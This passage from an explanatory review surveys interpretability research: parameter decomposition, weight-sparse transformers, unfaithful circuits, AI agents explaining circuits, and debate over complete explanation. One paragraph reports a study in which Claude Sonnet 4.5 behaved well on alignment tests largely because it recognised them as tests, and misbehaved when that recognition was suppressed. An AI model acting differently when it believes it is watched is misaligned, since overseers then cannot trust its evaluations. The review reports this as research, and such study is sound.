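As Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey explain in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), this version uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on a given input. It adds up the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and adjusts the components until the output matches the original network's. It also favours simple components, which involve few weight matrices and have low rank.

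Each of these components is as large as the whole network, so ten thousand of them for a network with 28 million weights would take 280 billion numbers. The stochastic version uses smaller pieces. It writes each weight matrix as

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads the activation along one direction, v_c, and writes the result along another, u_c. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the pieces can act on features in superposition.

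A small extra network predicts how much each piece matters at each token, as a number g_c between 0 and 1. To test the prediction, the method multiplies each piece by a random number between g_c and 1 and runs the network again. This leaves a piece with g_c = 1 unchanged and scales a piece with g_c = 0 by anything from 0 to 1. The output should stay the same whichever random numbers are used.

This test is harder to pass than one that removes all the unneeded pieces at once. Two pieces with opposite effects could disappear together without changing the output, but removing only one would change it, so both count as needed. The test also discourages splitting one mechanism into narrow copies. If a decomposition used ten copies and marked only the one that suits the current input as needed, the random numbers would also switch on some of the other nine, and the output would be far too large.

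### From a small language model to a large one

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, made the test harder by adding multipliers chosen to do as much damage as possible. They applied this method, called VPD, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, decomposing the 28 million outside the token embeddings. They found about 10,000 working pieces, of which an average of 205 mattered at each token.

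VPD did not seem to split features. It always used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, even as the number available varied from half the usual number to four times as many. A piece counted as used if it was active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders trained on the same model used nearly all their latents. This is good evidence, though from small models, that much of the splitting in dictionaries comes from how they are trained.

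The pieces also helped with attention superposition. Several heads in one layer attend to the previous token, and the researchers traced this behaviour to one piece of the query matrix and one of the key matrix, each spread over several heads. Removing the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most other query pieces changed little.

The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the pieces that mattered at each token, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its training. The equivalent figure for GPT-4 was 10% with only one layer replaced by a dictionary, though the two models are too different for a close comparison. VPD also remained vulnerable to damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces. After 20 steps of searching for such a combination, the output differed from the original by 0.83 nats on average. After 320 steps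 it differed by 40 nats, and the predictions were useless. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such attacks isn't necessarily desirable, but they also saw hints that some pieces carried out two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activation along v_c was positive or negative.

The team behind *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* wrote in a forum post announcing it that the approach was "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai got discouraging results in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) when they tried VPD on single weight matrices from larger models. They showed a language model four texts on which one piece was active and a fifth on which a different piece was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

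| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues think VPD struggles because it learns partly from changes in the final output, so the training signal must pass back through all the later layers. Their method trains the pieces to reproduce the matrix's own output. It also ties each piece to a feature in the residual stream, so the piece is active only when the feature is. On Qwen3-8B, removing pieces linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD.

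However, the new method finds those features with the same kind of sparse encoder that dictionaries use, and it drops the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, that requirement prevents splitting. The method may therefore have reached larger models by giving up VPD's main advantage. Cao and colleagues did not test whether its pieces split as their number grows. The largest model they decomposed completely was GPT-2 small, and for Qwen3-8B they decomposed one of about 250 matrices.

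Ordinary neurons may also be better units of analysis than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that neurons in multilayer perceptrons give as sparse a description as sparse autoencoders do, and used these neurons to trace circuits without a learned dictionary.

### Training networks with few connections

Developers could also train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and zeroed all but the largest entries of each weight matrix after every training step. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily take part in many computations.

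They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of nodes (neurons and similar small units), that could still do the task with all other nodes held at their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

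The circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects opening quotation marks, and the sign of another neuron's activation shows whether the mark is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to find the mark and copies the sign to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Another circuit averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would inflate it. Both made the full model produce the wrong number of brackets, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The explanation therefore predicted the model's behavior in cases it was not fitted to, which few of the explanations in earlier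 sections have done.

But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Leo Gao, who led the study, calls this a "terrible cost" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. The team also struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and thinks sparse models are unlikely ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

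One way to limit the computation needed is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a small dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to output the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second example. They suggest building such a model only for a narrow, important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take less computation than explaining everything.

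### Small circuits that mislead

A small circuit may be able to do a task in a different way from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained similar models on children's stories and confirmed that sparse ones usually have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that does a task the model had no reason to learn, continuing a sentence with "when" if it mentioned a girl and "is" if it mentioned a boy. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. A sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", took about 10 nodes.

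In another test, the model had to predict the last word of sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Many of the circuits used the second method, so they failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those sentences, so it must usually have been using a different method.

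These results concern the search rather than sparse training. Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero instead of to their averages, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. A researcher who works on parameter decomposition replied that the search can exploit nodes whose effects cancel, and recommended VPD's remedy of letting an adversary choose which nodes outside the circuit to switch off. The researcher suspected, but had not checked, that recent circuits built from neurons have the same problem.

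In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. One program picked out verbs of speech such as "called" and "shouted".

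To score a description, they restored the weight only where the program marked it as important, and then only where it did not. For a description to pass, the first test must recover at least 75% of the lost performance and the second at most 25%. The description must also apply to no more than half of the text, since otherwise one that applied everywhere would pass. The table shows how many nonzero weights in the multilayer perceptrons had a description that reliably passed on new text.

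| Model | Weights | Reliably described |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' Python model | sparse | 15% |
| Model trained on children's stories | sparse | 9.6% |
| Same design and stories | dense | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M | dense | 0.4% |

Sparsity clearly helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description. Many of those weights barely affect the output. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed the test for such a description. The test covers only when a weight matters, so a weight can pass without anyone knowing what it contributes.

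Researchers can apply less drastic constraints to larger models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling, a model with 8 billion parameters and a built-in module of concepts that people are meant to understand. Adding the module changed the rate at which loss falls with computation by a small, fixed amount. This is much better than a hundredfold increase in computation, but a fixed difference in the rate still produces a gap that grows with scale. Being able to read the concepts also doesn't explain how the rest of the network computes them.

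### AI systems as the readers

Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each circuit they explained by hand. At that rate, explaining a million circuits would take one person more than 2,700 years. AI systems could remove this limit, and researchers have automated most of the steps separately. *MechRL* (2026) trains an agent to find the components of a circuit, though not to interpret them. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes agents that choose which features to study and refine their own explanations.

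Checking the explanations is harder. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six circuits that people had already explained. The agent proposed hypotheses, designed experiments and revised its conclusions, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its explanations often matched the published ones, but so did those of a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered once.

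The match was weak evidence, because the model had apparently memorised at least one of the published circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. Some of the published explanations were also doubtful. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts, it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly disagreed with the published explanation would have received a lower score.

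In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs. They tested agents based on four language models. The best agent assigned 79% of the components to the correct role out of five, whereas always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. A different agent correctly described 83% of the tasks. The agents did less well at describing exactly what each component does, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

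The stronger agents usually formed reasonable hypotheses but tested them badly. Some planned incomplete experiments or wrote code that failed, and some never settled on an answer. The agent that planned experiments best, based on GPT-5.4, wrote code that ran without errors only 52% of the time. Newer models may well do better. The circuits were easy, averaging two components each. On a more realistic circuit, which adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, one agent explained eight of ten components correctly.

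In all these studies of circuits, the agents were given a circuit or a behaviour to investigate, so none shows that an AI system can explain a large network from scratch. Faster analysis by AI agents would help most where the obstacle is the number of things to explain, as with rare features. It would not by itself reduce a dictionary's error floor, though the agents might invent a method that does.

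### Learning concepts from AlphaZero

In the 2019 forecast, Olah also worried that networks more capable than people would use concepts people find alien. Chess is a good test of this because programs have long played better than people, and researchers can check whether a player has learned something. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They searched for a direction in its activations that separated positions along its preferred line of play from those along worse alternatives. They then kept only concepts that another network could learn from example positions and that were easier to express in terms of AlphaZero's games than human games, which was their measure of novelty.

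Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar ones, and tried again on new positions. All four did better the second time. People can therefore learn at least some concepts that go beyond human play. But four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. The researchers had also discarded concepts that a network could not learn from examples, so the study cannot show how many concepts people would be unable to learn.

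The grandmasters learned to choose better moves, but that doesn't explain how AlphaZero finds them. Chess is also an unusually favourable case, because the players already understood the positions and could use the program to see what happens after each move. An alien concept in a language model might concern something nobody knows how to check.

### Whether to aim for a complete explanation

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave up on complete reverse engineering. The team now chooses specific problems in AI safety, measures progress on them directly, and tries the simplest methods first.

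Part of its case rests on experiments. The team expected classifiers built on dictionary latents to work better than others on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also showed how much researchers can do with a partial explanation. The model had behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction linked to this recognition, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and dictionaries did not improve on it.

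The team also cites dictionary error that "shows no signs of going away" and self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one. Researchers have observed both, but the claim that they will persist is a forecast. The team's decision to change course also depends on its priorities, including its view that research should pay off within about ten years. It does not rule out complete explanations succeeding with more time.

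Leo Gao defends the more ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, citing how much simpler circuits have become. In 2022, researchers used over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence, and their explanation left out the multilayer perceptrons. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that this compares specially trained models with an existing one. Drori's results also raise doubts about whether the simplest circuits are faithful.

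Gao also writes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can devise. Gao takes this to mean that there is plenty of progress left to measure, though it could equally mean that the goal is very far away. The next step in the plan is a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, which might reveal recurring patterns that make GPT-2 easier to interpret. No experiment has tested whether it would, and Gao accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

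Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that a suitable explanation exists. They think it unlikely that a paragraph could capture the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes. If a paragraph could, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large model. A shorter account would leave out unusual cases, where many of the dangers lie. They recommend studying patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule.

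Their evidence is the field's past failures. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave almost the same results after researchers replaced the weights in some of the network's layers with random values. An analysis of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla took months and only partly explained the model's behaviour. These failures show that particular tools did not work. The article also appeared before the studies of sparse transformers and VPD described above.

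The argument about size is weaker than it looks. Fewer than one in a thousand possible files can be shortened by even 11 bits, but trained weights are far from random, and an explanation only has to account for what they do, not reproduce each one. A one-line rule explains how Newgas's network for computing pairwise ANDs works, even though the network has 100,000 input weights. Nobody knows whether large language models have rules like that.

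People could also use a long explanation of a network as they use an encyclopedia or a large program, by looking up the part they need. But a commenter on Gao's post objects that to be certain of an answer about one part, a person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, which requires an account of the whole. The commenter therefore considers full human understanding unattainable. This argument is strong against certainty but weaker against explanations that are merely reliable. The commenter once thought reliable explanations were more achievable, but now doubts this because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer.
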